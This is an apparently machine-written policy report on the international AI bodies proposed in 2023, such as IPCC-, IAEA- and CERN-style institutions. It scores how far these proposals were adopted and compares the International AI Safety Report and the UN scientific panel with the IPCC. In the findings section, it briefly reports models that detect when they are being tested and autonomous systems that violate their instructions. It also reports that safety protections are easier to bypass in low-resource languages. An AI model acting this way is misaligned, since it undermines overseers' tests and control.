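# International AI institutions proposed in 2023: which were adopted and which were not

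## The AI policy window of 2023 and the institutions proposed in it

In 2023 company executives, scientists, former heads of government and the Secretary-General of the United Nations called for new international institutions to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Most suggested an existing body as a template. Some wanted an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Others wanted a joint laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva, or a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Scholars also often cited the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel. The proposals mainly concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.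 The usual argument for international action was that people in one country can use, misuse or be harmed by a model trained in another, so national rules alone would leave gaps.

### What a policy window is

The American political scientist John Kingdon used the term policy window for a short period in which a previously unattainable change becomes possible. He described policy-making as three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something governments ought to fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and the will of those in office. When the three meet, a window opens, and what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, people who spend their own time, money and reputation on a proposal, have a chance to get it adopted. The essay *New Global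 Governance Window* applies the model to AI and cites Kingdon's view that such windows are rare, brief and mostly unpredictable, except for those that recur on a schedule, such as budget renewals.

The same essay relays two objections to Kingdon's model. Later scholars faulted it for "lacking political realism", because the streams may converge by accident or not at all. Kingdon also built it on national politics, and it has rarely been applied at the global level so far. The second objection matters a good deal here, because a national bill needs only one legislature, while an international agency needs political will from many governments at the same time, including those whose companies it would inspect.

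### The sequence of events

Attention to AI rose quickly after the end of 2022, and the main calls for international action came within about eight months of one another.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
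- 16 May: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee and asked for licensing of the most powerful models.
- 22 May: Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which included a request for an inspectorate on the lines of the IAEA.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement, signed by leading scientists and executives, that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
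- 12 June: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke in favour of an agency like the IAEA.
- 18 July: the UN Security Council debated AI, a meeting that SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists among the year's arms control events.
- 1 and 2 November: the United Kingdom held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments agreed a declaration on frontier AI and backed a scientific report.

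Within days of the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the G7 group of rich democracies released a voluntary code of conduct for developers (Lang, 2023, *AI governance on a global stage*). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration (Lang's count of twenty-nine countries includes the EU). Lang also noticed that officials had moved from discussing how to regulate particular uses of AI to discussing whether to regulate the models themselves.

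The politics stream was clearly moving. The problem stream was moving too, but on the basis of forecasts, because most of the harms described in the letters and testimony had not yet appeared. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, blames much of what followed on this reliance on forecasts. He argues that rules for systems that do not exist yet impose burdens immediately but bring benefits only later, and that people lose credibility when their warnings don't come true. He concludes that the window was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". His cases are a failed Californian bill, Biden's order and the EU's AI Act, which are national or regional, so they bear only indirectly on international bodies. He also grants that his argument weakens if dangerous capabilities arrive abruptly, without smaller accidents first, because waiting for a better moment would then be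 a mistake.

The policy stream already contained proposals by 2023. A scholar had sketched a treaty on emerging technologies in 2013, France and Canada had planned an intergovernmental panel on AI in 2018, and proposals for an enforcement agency were several years old. This fits Kingdon's account, in which solutions can exist before the problems they are applied to. Two surveys that scholars made during the window give a fair basis for judging whether any of these proposals was ready to adopt.

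### What an international institution can do

Six functions cover nearly everything that people proposed.

Assessing evidence requires the least of states. Experts review published research and give governments a common account of a problem without telling them what to do. The IPCC's motto is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Government representatives review its key documents line by line, while scientists check that each change agrees with the underlying report. This method depends on existing research. One recent IPCC assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites those figures to show how little comparable research existed on the risks of advanced AI.

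Standards set out how developers should test, secure and release their systems, so that regulators do not each have to work this out alone and companies do not face different rules in every market. They can work without compulsion. For example, many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, adopt its standards because they think it is in their interest. But international committees write standards slowly, and a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later.

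Systems for monitoring compliance vary in how intrusive they are. Under the Paris climate agreement, states report on themselves. FATF and ICAO go further and review whether a country has adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether it applies them. IAEA safeguards, which include on-site inspections, are the most intrusive. The nearest equivalent for AI would be finding and inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, partly because states fear that inspectors will pass secrets to their rivals. But a large AI project is difficult to hide, at least for now, because training an advanced model takes so much computing hardware.

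Countries can enforce aviation standards by closing their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification, and Ho and colleagues suggest that they could enforce AI standards by refusing AI products from uncertified countries. Other enforcement tools include bans, licences, registers of key equipment and controls on inputs. States can use some of these without an international body. By mid-2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting sales of advanced chips or chip-making machines to China.

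Joint research projects such as CERN and the ITER fusion project pool money, staff and computing power. Safety was the obvious subject for a joint AI project, but its researchers would need access to the inner workings of models that companies guard as their most valuable property. The project might also draw safety specialists away from the laboratories doing the risky work.

Spreading access to AI was the proposed function that mattered most to many poorer countries. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, funds vaccine development and negotiates bulk contracts for low-income countries, and a similar partnership could buy or build AI systems for people the market serves badly. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help much where electricity, schooling and local firms are lacking. They also see a conflict in the design, since the powerful general-purpose systems such a body distributes may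 be dangerous.

### The two inventories

Ho and colleagues, eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, published their scheme in July 2023. It starts with eight functions, in two groups. The first group covers research and diffusion: safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier systems, and distributing them. The second covers rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper lists existing international efforts for only three of the eight functions. The OECD, the G7 and two other bodies were building consensus, two technical organisations were writing standards, and export controls covered chips.

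*International Institutions for Advanced AI* groups the functions it identifies into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on advanced AI. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced systems and widen access to them, and an AI Safety Project would do technical research. The paper is cautious about all four, even the Commission. It calls the Commission's aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but says the Commission might fail to produce consensus if it tried to represent every government. It suggests that a smaller and less official scientific panel might keep up better with advances in AI.

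The wider survey came in September. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, collected proposals from the scholarly literature, think tanks, companies and campaigners, and sorted them by function into seven models:

1. scientific consensus-building;
2. political consensus-building and norm-setting;
3. coordination of policy and regulation;
4. enforcement of standards or restrictions;
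5. stabilisation and emergency response;
6. international joint research;
7. distribution of benefits and access.

The version of the report that Maas summarised on a web forum on 27 September 2023 counted forty-seven proposed institutions, and the full report counts forty-nine. Both use "institution" broadly, to include treaty organisations with their own staff, small secretariats that serve a single treaty, and informal groups of states such as the G7.

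The two lists overlap heavily but use different categories. Ho and colleagues put standard-setting and monitoring into one organisation, while Maas and Villalobos separate coordination from enforcement and so have to list that organisation under both. The separation is useful because a body can write standards for decades while nobody checks whether anyone follows them. The longer list also includes an emergency body, missing from the shorter one, that would give early warning of an AI accident and coordinate the response. This was one of the least developed parts of the literature. Maas and Villalobos found two proposals for such a body, against well over a dozen for enforcement, and no one seems to have used the obvious nuclear precedent, the 1986 convention that obliges states to notify others of an accident.

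Maas and Villalobos also describe five options for governments: relying on the reach of their own laws abroad, applying existing international law to AI, adapting existing bodies, creating a new body on an existing model, or creating a wholly new kind of body. They warn that states had for some years preferred extending existing arrangements to founding new ones, and that the United States in particular had moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. These trends were a reason to expect difficulty for the more ambitious proposals even before any government had rejected one.

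The table matches the well-known labels to the functions. Gavi is there because access had no label as famous as the other four.

| Label | What the body does | What the label stood for in AI proposals | Model in Ho and colleagues | Model in Maas and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assesses climate research for governments | Assessing evidence | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building |
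| ICAO | Sets aviation standards and reviews states against them | Setting standards and checking states' regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordination of policy and regulation |
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear material and facilities | Monitoring and enforcement | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Mainly enforcement |
| CERN | Runs a shared physics laboratory | Joint research | AI Safety Project | International joint research |
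| Gavi | Funds and buys vaccines for poorer countries | Spreading access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access |

The match is loosest for the IAEA. Besides carrying out inspections, the agency keeps a bank of nuclear fuel, which writers on access cite as a precedent, and helps countries with safety standards, so Maas and Villalobos also list it under coordination and distribution. Two people could both ask for an "IAEA for AI" and want quite different things. "CERN for AI" was hardly more precise. It could mean a safety laboratory, an open supercomputing centre for academics, or a single project with a monopoly on the most dangerous research. The last of these has more in common with the 1946 plan to put atomic energy under one international authority than with CERN. Ho (2023) argues in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a short companion to the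 longer paper, that analogies are a useful start but that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology.

### Drafted texts and analogies

Labelling a proposed institution leaves most of its design undecided. Maas and Villalobos list some of the open questions: whether one body should combine several mandates, as the IAEA does; whether it should do the work itself or steer existing organisations; whether to begin with a treaty or an informal club; whether to decide by consensus or majority vote; and how to revise the mandate as the technology changes. They judged most proposals in the literature to be vague about the attributes an institution would need.

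OpenAI's request and Guterres's remarks relied on analogies to existing institutions. So did the call from the Elders, a group of former world leaders, which named the IAEA as a model and asked states to have the UN's International Law Commission draft a treaty, but did not offer a text. The calls for a CERN for AI also relied on analogy, though LAION, a group that promotes open AI research, specified that the machine it wanted should have at least 100,000 advanced processors.

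Several scholars went further and worked out mechanisms in enough detail for a ministry to estimate their cost, but without drafting legal articles that diplomats could sign. Ho and colleagues described four models at this level of detail. Robert Trager and co-authors designed an organisation that would certify countries, with trade barriers against those that failed. Oliver Guest proposed an agency that would verify compliance with training rules through features built into chips and through site visits. Geoff Mulgan and others listed six activities for an AI observatory, starting with a standard database of incidents.

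There were few actual treaty drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) notes this and offers one, with fourteen articles that would prohibit AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computation. Miotti borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier 2023 draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also lists among the treaty proposals. Only the prohibition is fully drafted. Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith over an agency to verify it, and Article V does the same for visits by independent evaluators, so the text leaves out the details of an inspectorate, the part most people had asked for. The treaty was also published in the month of the Bletchley summit, which was late to get onto that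 summit's agenda.

Governments were negotiating one AI treaty throughout 2023, independently of the new proposals. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had a *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) by 6 January, before the pause letter and the IAEA speeches. By 7 July it had a *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with some provisions provisionally agreed. The treaty's subject was human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the bodies in the table above, it had a committee, a chair and a text before the policy window was fully open.

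A fuller draft for the most ambitious aim came in November 2025, two years after Bletchley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while leaving current, safe applications in use. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI.

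## How to decide whether a proposal was adopted

A simple yes or no would be misleading for most of the 2023 proposals. Governments sometimes built only one part of what was proposed. Sometimes the proposed institution exists under another name. For example, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does much of what people meant by an IPCC for AI. Some governments set up national institutes to test models when the proposal was for an international inspectorate. A few outcomes, such as the Council of Europe's AI treaty, look like responses to a proposal but began earlier.

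Governments could be said to have adopted none of these proposals or most of them, depending on how strictly one defines adoption. It helps to ask separately how closely an outcome resembles a proposal and whether the proposal influenced it.

### The adoption score

The adoption score measures how closely the outcome resembles the proposal. It was created for this report and is not an established measure in the scholarly literature. A rater compares the two on five features and gives each 0, 1 or 2 points, for a total between 0 and 10.

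| Feature | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Does none of the proposed tasks | Does a lesser task, or part of the main one | Does the main task |
| Powers | Has none of the proposed powers | Has weaker ones, such as requesting information that the proposal let it demand | Has the proposed powers or close equivalents |
| Membership | One country, or a group without the participants that matter | Some of the necessary participants | Most of the necessary participants |
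| Legal form | Statements only, with no signed text | A signed arrangement, looser than the proposal asked for | The proposed form, or one that binds as firmly |
| Resources | No dedicated money, staff or equipment | Some, but well short of the proposed scale | Roughly the proposed scale |

The rater always scores an institution against its proposal. An advisory panel needs no power to compel anyone, so a panel without it can still earn 2 points for powers. Modest proposals can therefore score well more easily than ambitious ones, which matters when comparing a scientific panel with an inspectorate. If a proposal doesn't specify a feature, the rater uses the existing institution on which the proposal was modeled as the benchmark.

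A rater scores each outcome twice, once under a strict reading and once under a lenient one. Under the strict reading, the rater counts only what is operating on the date of scoring, judges each body separately, and scores against adoption when in doubt. Under the lenient reading, the rater also counts plans that members have signed, judges related bodies together, and accepts near equivalents. A call to create something earns no points under either reading, even if it comes from the UN Secretary-General, because otherwise one proposal could count as the adoption of another.

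The verdict follows the strict score, since announcements are cheap and the lenient reading gives them more credit. There are five possible verdicts:

- Adopted: 8 points or more, including 2 for function.
- Adopted in part: 4 to 7 points, for an outcome that follows the proposed design with pieces missing.
- Renamed and narrowed: 4 to 7 points, for a body that does the main task under another name and with a smaller remit.
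- Replaced by a substitute: 3 points or fewer, where a different arrangement took over part of the purpose.
- Unadopted: 3 points or fewer, where nothing did.

An outcome that scores 0 for function cannot rank above a substitute, whatever its total. Without this rule, a large, well-funded organisation that did something else could count as partial adoption. The boundaries between categories are somewhat arbitrary, and a proposal with 3 points may differ very little from one with 4. Where the lenient score would change the verdict, readers need to see both scores.

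The score also weights the five features equally, although an inspectorate without powers is surely a worse failure than one with a small budget. Vague proposals also tend to score higher, because almost any outcome resembles a vague request. The score does not measure whether the outcome works, whether the proposal was a good idea, or what would have happened without it.

### Testing for cause

A high score is compatible with the proposal having had no influence at all. Four tests bear on causation, and they differ in strength.

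The timing test is whether the outcome came after the proposal. If it came before, the proposal did not cause it, but coming after is only weak evidence of influence, because hundreds of people were making similar suggestions. Publication dates can also mislead, because ideas may circulate before a paper is published. Ho and colleagues, for example, published their paper in July 2023, but they thank participants in seminars held in September 2022 and June 2023 for discussing early versions.

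One test is whether people who wrote the proposal also helped to design the outcome. Such overlap is fairly good evidence that the proposal was adopted, but the same people may have pressed for the idea in several places, which makes it hard to credit any one paper.

The easiest test is whether the founding documents cite the proposal. A citation shows at least that the drafters knew of it. A missing citation shows less, because diplomatic texts tend to cite earlier diplomatic texts rather than academic papers.

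Finally, work on an institution may have begun before it was proposed, in which case the proposal could at most have sped up the work or changed its content. Ho and colleagues listed the Council of Europe treaty, along with the United Kingdom's planned taskforce on large AI models, among the efforts already in progress, so the treaty does not count as a response to the 2023 calls.

If an outcome passes only the timing test and nobody had already begun work on it, the proposal is a possible influence. Shared authors or a citation would make it a probable influence. These labels do not affect the score.

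### A worked example: the Frontier AI Collaborative

The Frontier AI Collaborative is an example of how the method works and where it is hard to apply. Ho and colleagues proposed it as a partnership of governments and companies that would spread access to advanced AI, modelled on Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, buy access to models from the leading laboratories or pay for new ones, and supply them on fair terms. It would also train people and build infrastructure.

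Ho and colleagues gave three reasons why companies might not do this on their own. The companies' models may work poorly in some languages or reflect the wrong values, their prices may be too high, and they may refuse to give local developers the deep access they need for fear of exposing company secrets.

The paper described a second purpose, which it called more speculative. Countries that agreed to stricter AI rules could receive the Collaborative's technology as a reward. A neutral coalition with powerful AI systems might also make it less dangerous for any one state to fall behind in an AI race. Scoring has to start from one purpose, and spreading benefits is the fairer choice because the paper put it first and presented it with more confidence.

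Three later developments at the UN resemble this plan. Only one of them exists.

The existing one is the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Representatives of nineteen countries and organisations signed its cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July 2026, after nearly two years of preparation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). By 23 November it had grown to 27 centres in five regions, according to a speech by Guterres reported by the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Its members plan joint training, open computing infrastructure and exchanges of knowledge. Tanzania's member is a science and technology university in Arusha. In The Citizen's *Tanzania enters Global AI network to drive digital transformation*, its vice chancellor listed summer schools, student exchanges, shared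 curricula, and cooperation on open data and open AI systems.

The second development is a global fund. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries (Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). In July he was still promising recommendations on the fund (Global Issues' *Guterres*, 2026), and in late November allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described it as his proposal.

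The third is more tentative. Participants at the Bridgetown summit in Barbados suggested shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the idea as a joint effort by governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of computing power. The summit also called for talks on a framework for managing AI risk.

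The fund and the GPU pools are only proposals, so they get no credit under either reading. Two careful raters could score the network, the only remaining part, as follows.

| Feature | Strict | Lenient | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 0 | 1 | The network does not supply advanced models. Training and open computing were part of the Collaborative's job, but the launch accounts describe them as plans. |
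| Powers | 0 | 0 | Nothing in the network's programme lets it buy models, set prices or attach conditions to access. |
| Membership | 1 | 2 | Centres in five regions take part, but they are mostly institutes, and the leading laboratories are absent from the accounts. |
| Legal form | 1 | 1 | Members signed a cooperation framework, which is looser than a partnership on Gavi's lines. |
| Resources | 0 | 1 | Members can offer contributions in kind, but the network has no fund behind it. |
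| Total | 2 | 5 | |

The raters differ by three points, one each on function, membership and resources. Neither is being unreasonable.

The disagreement about function is over when a plan starts to count. The network was less than five months old at the Bridgetown summit, and a lenient rater can fairly say that institutions need time to begin work.

Whether the network's membership matches the proposal depends on who the Collaborative's members were supposed to be. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch, names signatories from the African Union and twelve countries, including Brazil, China, Germany, India and Kenya. A lenient rater can argue that this is roughly what Ho and colleagues asked for, since they wanted states as members and laboratories as suppliers. A strict rater can reply that the list omits the United States, home to several of the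 leading laboratories, and that a research institute cannot commit a national budget.

Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* describes the network as a way to make in-kind contributions available from universities and others. The lenient rater gives a point for resources based on this offer, but the strict rater requires dedicated money or equipment before giving one.

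The verdict is "replaced by a substitute", based on the strict score of 2. The lenient score of 5 would make it "adopted in part". The strict verdict seems right, since the core of the plan was to supply advanced AI to countries that lack it, and the network does not do that. A rater who started from the Collaborative's second purpose, rewarding countries for accepting AI rules and calming a race, would reach the same verdict even on the lenient reading. Training courses do neither, so the function score would fall to 0 and the lenient total to 4. If fair raters can differ by three points on one outcome, a gap of one or two points between proposals means very little.

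The score would change quickly if the fund opened. If it had the full $3 billion and spent it on computing power for poorer countries, even a strict rater would have to give 1 for function and 1 or 2 for resources, since Ho and colleagues gave no budget to compare it with. If membership and legal form stayed as they are, the strict total would be 4 or 5, enough for "adopted in part". Function would probably not reach 2, because the UN is aiming lower than frontier AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) says the least prepared countries should first get a minimum of computing power, data and skills, plus the ability to reuse existing models. It also reports that 59 per cent of UN member states, and 84 per cent of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024.

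The lower aim may well be the better one, since a Collaborative that shipped frontier models everywhere might have scored 9 and still helped less than a good set of training centres. The UN's scientific panel came to share Ho and colleagues' doubts about access alone. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (November 2026) summarises the panel as finding that access does not in itself ensure benefits and that building frontier models is only one of several routes. The panel also found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

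### Did the Collaborative lead to the UN network?

The Collaborative passes the timing test because it was proposed before the UN plans. Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group behind those plans, formed in October 2023, three months after the paper, according to Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development*. Its final report in September 2024 recommended a capacity development network and a global fund. The Collaborative also passes the test of whether similar work was already in progress, at least by Ho and colleagues' own count, since their table of existing international efforts listed none for access to AI.

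The other tests do not support the claim that the Collaborative was adopted. The introduction to the UN's 2025 financing report traces the fund to the Advisory Body and to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement that called for the report, and does not mention the Collaborative. Fudan University likewise presents the network as a response to the Compact and to that report. None of the paper's eleven authors appears in the accounts of who built the network.

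Those accounts also disagree with each other. Fudan University says that its centre led the preparations with institutions from Senegal, India and elsewhere, and that it took the lead in planning the interim secretariat and drafting the rules. Riyadh Daily credits Saudi Arabia and Kenya with mobilising governments, and Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, a report of a session at the February 2026 summit in India, also traces the initial momentum to those two countries. Both claims could be true, because one group may have gathered support while another wrote the texts. But a sponsor's own account is weak evidence of who caused what, and so is a company's or scholar's claim that an institution was their idea.

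Documents link the Advisory Body to the network through the Compact and then the 2025 report. The Collaborative may have influenced the Advisory Body, but there is no positive evidence that it did. Both may instead have drawn on older models such as Gavi and the Global Fund, which were familiar to people who worked on development.

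## The IPCC-style scientific panel

Governments went much further with a scientific panel than with the Frontier AI Collaborative. Within three years of the 2023 proposals, they had two bodies assessing the evidence on AI for policymakers. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit and reached its second edition in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Neither body follows the IPCC closely. The biggest difference is that governments approve the IPCC's summaries but have no power over the text of the AI reports.

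### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its 195 member governments meet in plenary to agree the rules, the budget and the outline of each report. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses the authors. The authors write a draft from published research and revise it after rounds of comments from outside experts and governments. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received about 78,000 comments.

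The IPCC's full reports run to thousands of pages, so most officials read only the summary for policymakers, the part that governments approve line by line. Their delegates decide by consensus, with the authors in the room. Much of the IPCC's authority comes from this process, because a government can hardly dismiss a text that its own delegates approved.

Delegates can also remove text from the summary. The economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the 2014 chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject. The chapter itself remained in the full report, but far fewer people read it than the summary.

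Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the science loses credibility if governments interfere too much, but that governments may ignore the findings if they have no part in the process. The IPCC handles this with several layers of procedure, which make it slow. Oweke puts its assessment cycle at six to seven years and notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

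### What people asked for in 2023

Ho and colleagues wanted their Commission on Frontier AI to be intergovernmental. Because there was little research for it to summarise, they suggested it might also hold workshops and publish research agendas to encourage more.

In August 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in *Foreign Affairs* for a global scientific body similar to the IPCC. In October Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, joined several co-signatories in the *Financial Times* to call for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They wanted independent experts to report regularly on AI's capabilities, its risks and what was likely to come next. The body would do no research of its own, and scientists would lead it rather than diplomats.

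That last condition already differed from the IPCC model, since government delegates have the final say over the Summary for Policymakers, the part of an IPCC report that most people read.

### The International AI Safety Report

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, took up the idea about a week after the October article. In a speech before the Bletchley summit, he proposed a global panel of experts nominated by the attending countries and cited the IPCC as an inspiration. The countries at the summit supported the plan, and Bengio agreed to chair the report.

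He has produced three versions so far:

- The interim report came out in May 2024, days before the next AI summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN.
- The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025. It had 96 contributors and ran to nearly 300 pages. The OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, had by then nominated an adviser too.
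- The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi. It had more than 100 contributors and over 200 pages. Bengio's team had also published two short updates in the autumn of 2025.

Advisers nominated by governments comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other experts decide what goes in the report. A government that "backs" the report nominates an adviser and allows its name to be used, but does not endorse each finding. This is a much weaker commitment than approving an IPCC summary.

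Even so, the United States, which has authority over most of the leading AI companies, did not back the 2026 edition, although it had taken part in the 2025 one. Bengio confirmed this to *Time* and said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts. China and the EU continued to back the report, and scientists working in the United States continued to contribute to it.

### The UN panel

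In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported. Member states accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact that month, but took another eleven months to agree on the terms.

Governments argued mostly about the panel's independence. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel on administrative matters, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records statements from both sides when the Assembly adopted the text on 26 August 2025.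 Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility", and Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution A/RES/79/325, set up a panel of 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel must publish one report a year, which should be useful for policy without prescribing it, and may add shorter thematic briefs. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that the same resolution created. Military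 uses of AI are outside its remit.

Governments can give their views when the co-chairs address the Assembly, up to twice a year, but no clause lets them approve or amend a report.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 nominees. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned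 bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Inquirer Plus.

Two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel despite their government's vote. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, co-chairs the panel with Bengio.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and released its preliminary report on 1 July. The report, with about 46 pages of text and 386 references, represents a "broad consensus", and members don't have to agree with every point. The United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027, and the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report* connects that next annual report to the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

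### What the reports found

The two bodies agree on most things about frontier AI. The 2026 Safety Report found that systems had kept improving in mathematics, coding and autonomous work. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Pre-release tests had also become less reliable, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), a summary of a session at the New Delhi summit, notes that Bengio named the rapid rise of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, as a main change since the 2025 edition.

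The UN panel came to similar conclusions about agents. It cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. It also found growing evidence that highly autonomous systems sometimes violate their instructions, and it found no reliable methods for keeping control of them.

Much of the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers other subjects, such as health, schools, farming, work, child safety and languages. The panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. One effect of uneven development is that machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also counted more than 40 types of instrument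 for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that these rarely include any measurement of whether they work.

The panel also said it had no firm conclusion on whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how it will affect employment, or how much it increases the danger of a deliberately caused pandemic. The 2023 proposals had suggested that a panel make predictions, but this one was cautious about doing so. At the launch, Bengio said that progress might stall or might speed up sharply as AI does more of the work of AI research, and that governments should prepare for either.

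### Comparison with the IPCC

| Feature | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Two UN agencies, 1988 | British government, with support from the countries at Bletchley, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Who takes part | 195 governments as members, with hundreds of authors per cycle | More than 100 experts, with advisers from about 30 countries and several organisations | 40 experts |
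| Who picks the experts | A bureau of scientists, from nominations | The chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends; the Assembly appoints |
| Who can block text | Governments, in the summary | The chair and the experts | The members, among themselves |
| Who pays | Governments, voluntarily; authors work unpaid | Mainly the British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, with UN staff support |
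| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About one year | One year |
| Age of the newest evidence at publication | About six months for the 2021 physical science report | About two months for the 2025 edition | About one month |

Without a government veto, the AI reports come out faster and avoid the kind of cut that Stavins complained about, but the panel's members still have to bargain over the text. According to the United Nations transcript of the July launch, Ressa said that forty people from very different backgrounds had to agree, so the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A panel member can't formally veto a sentence as a government delegation can, but the need for consensus among forty people still tends to remove the boldest claims. The resolution leaves open how members should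 settle disagreements, and in February the British delegate asked the panel to agree on its working methods and publish them. In the IPCC, a plenary of governments sets such rules.

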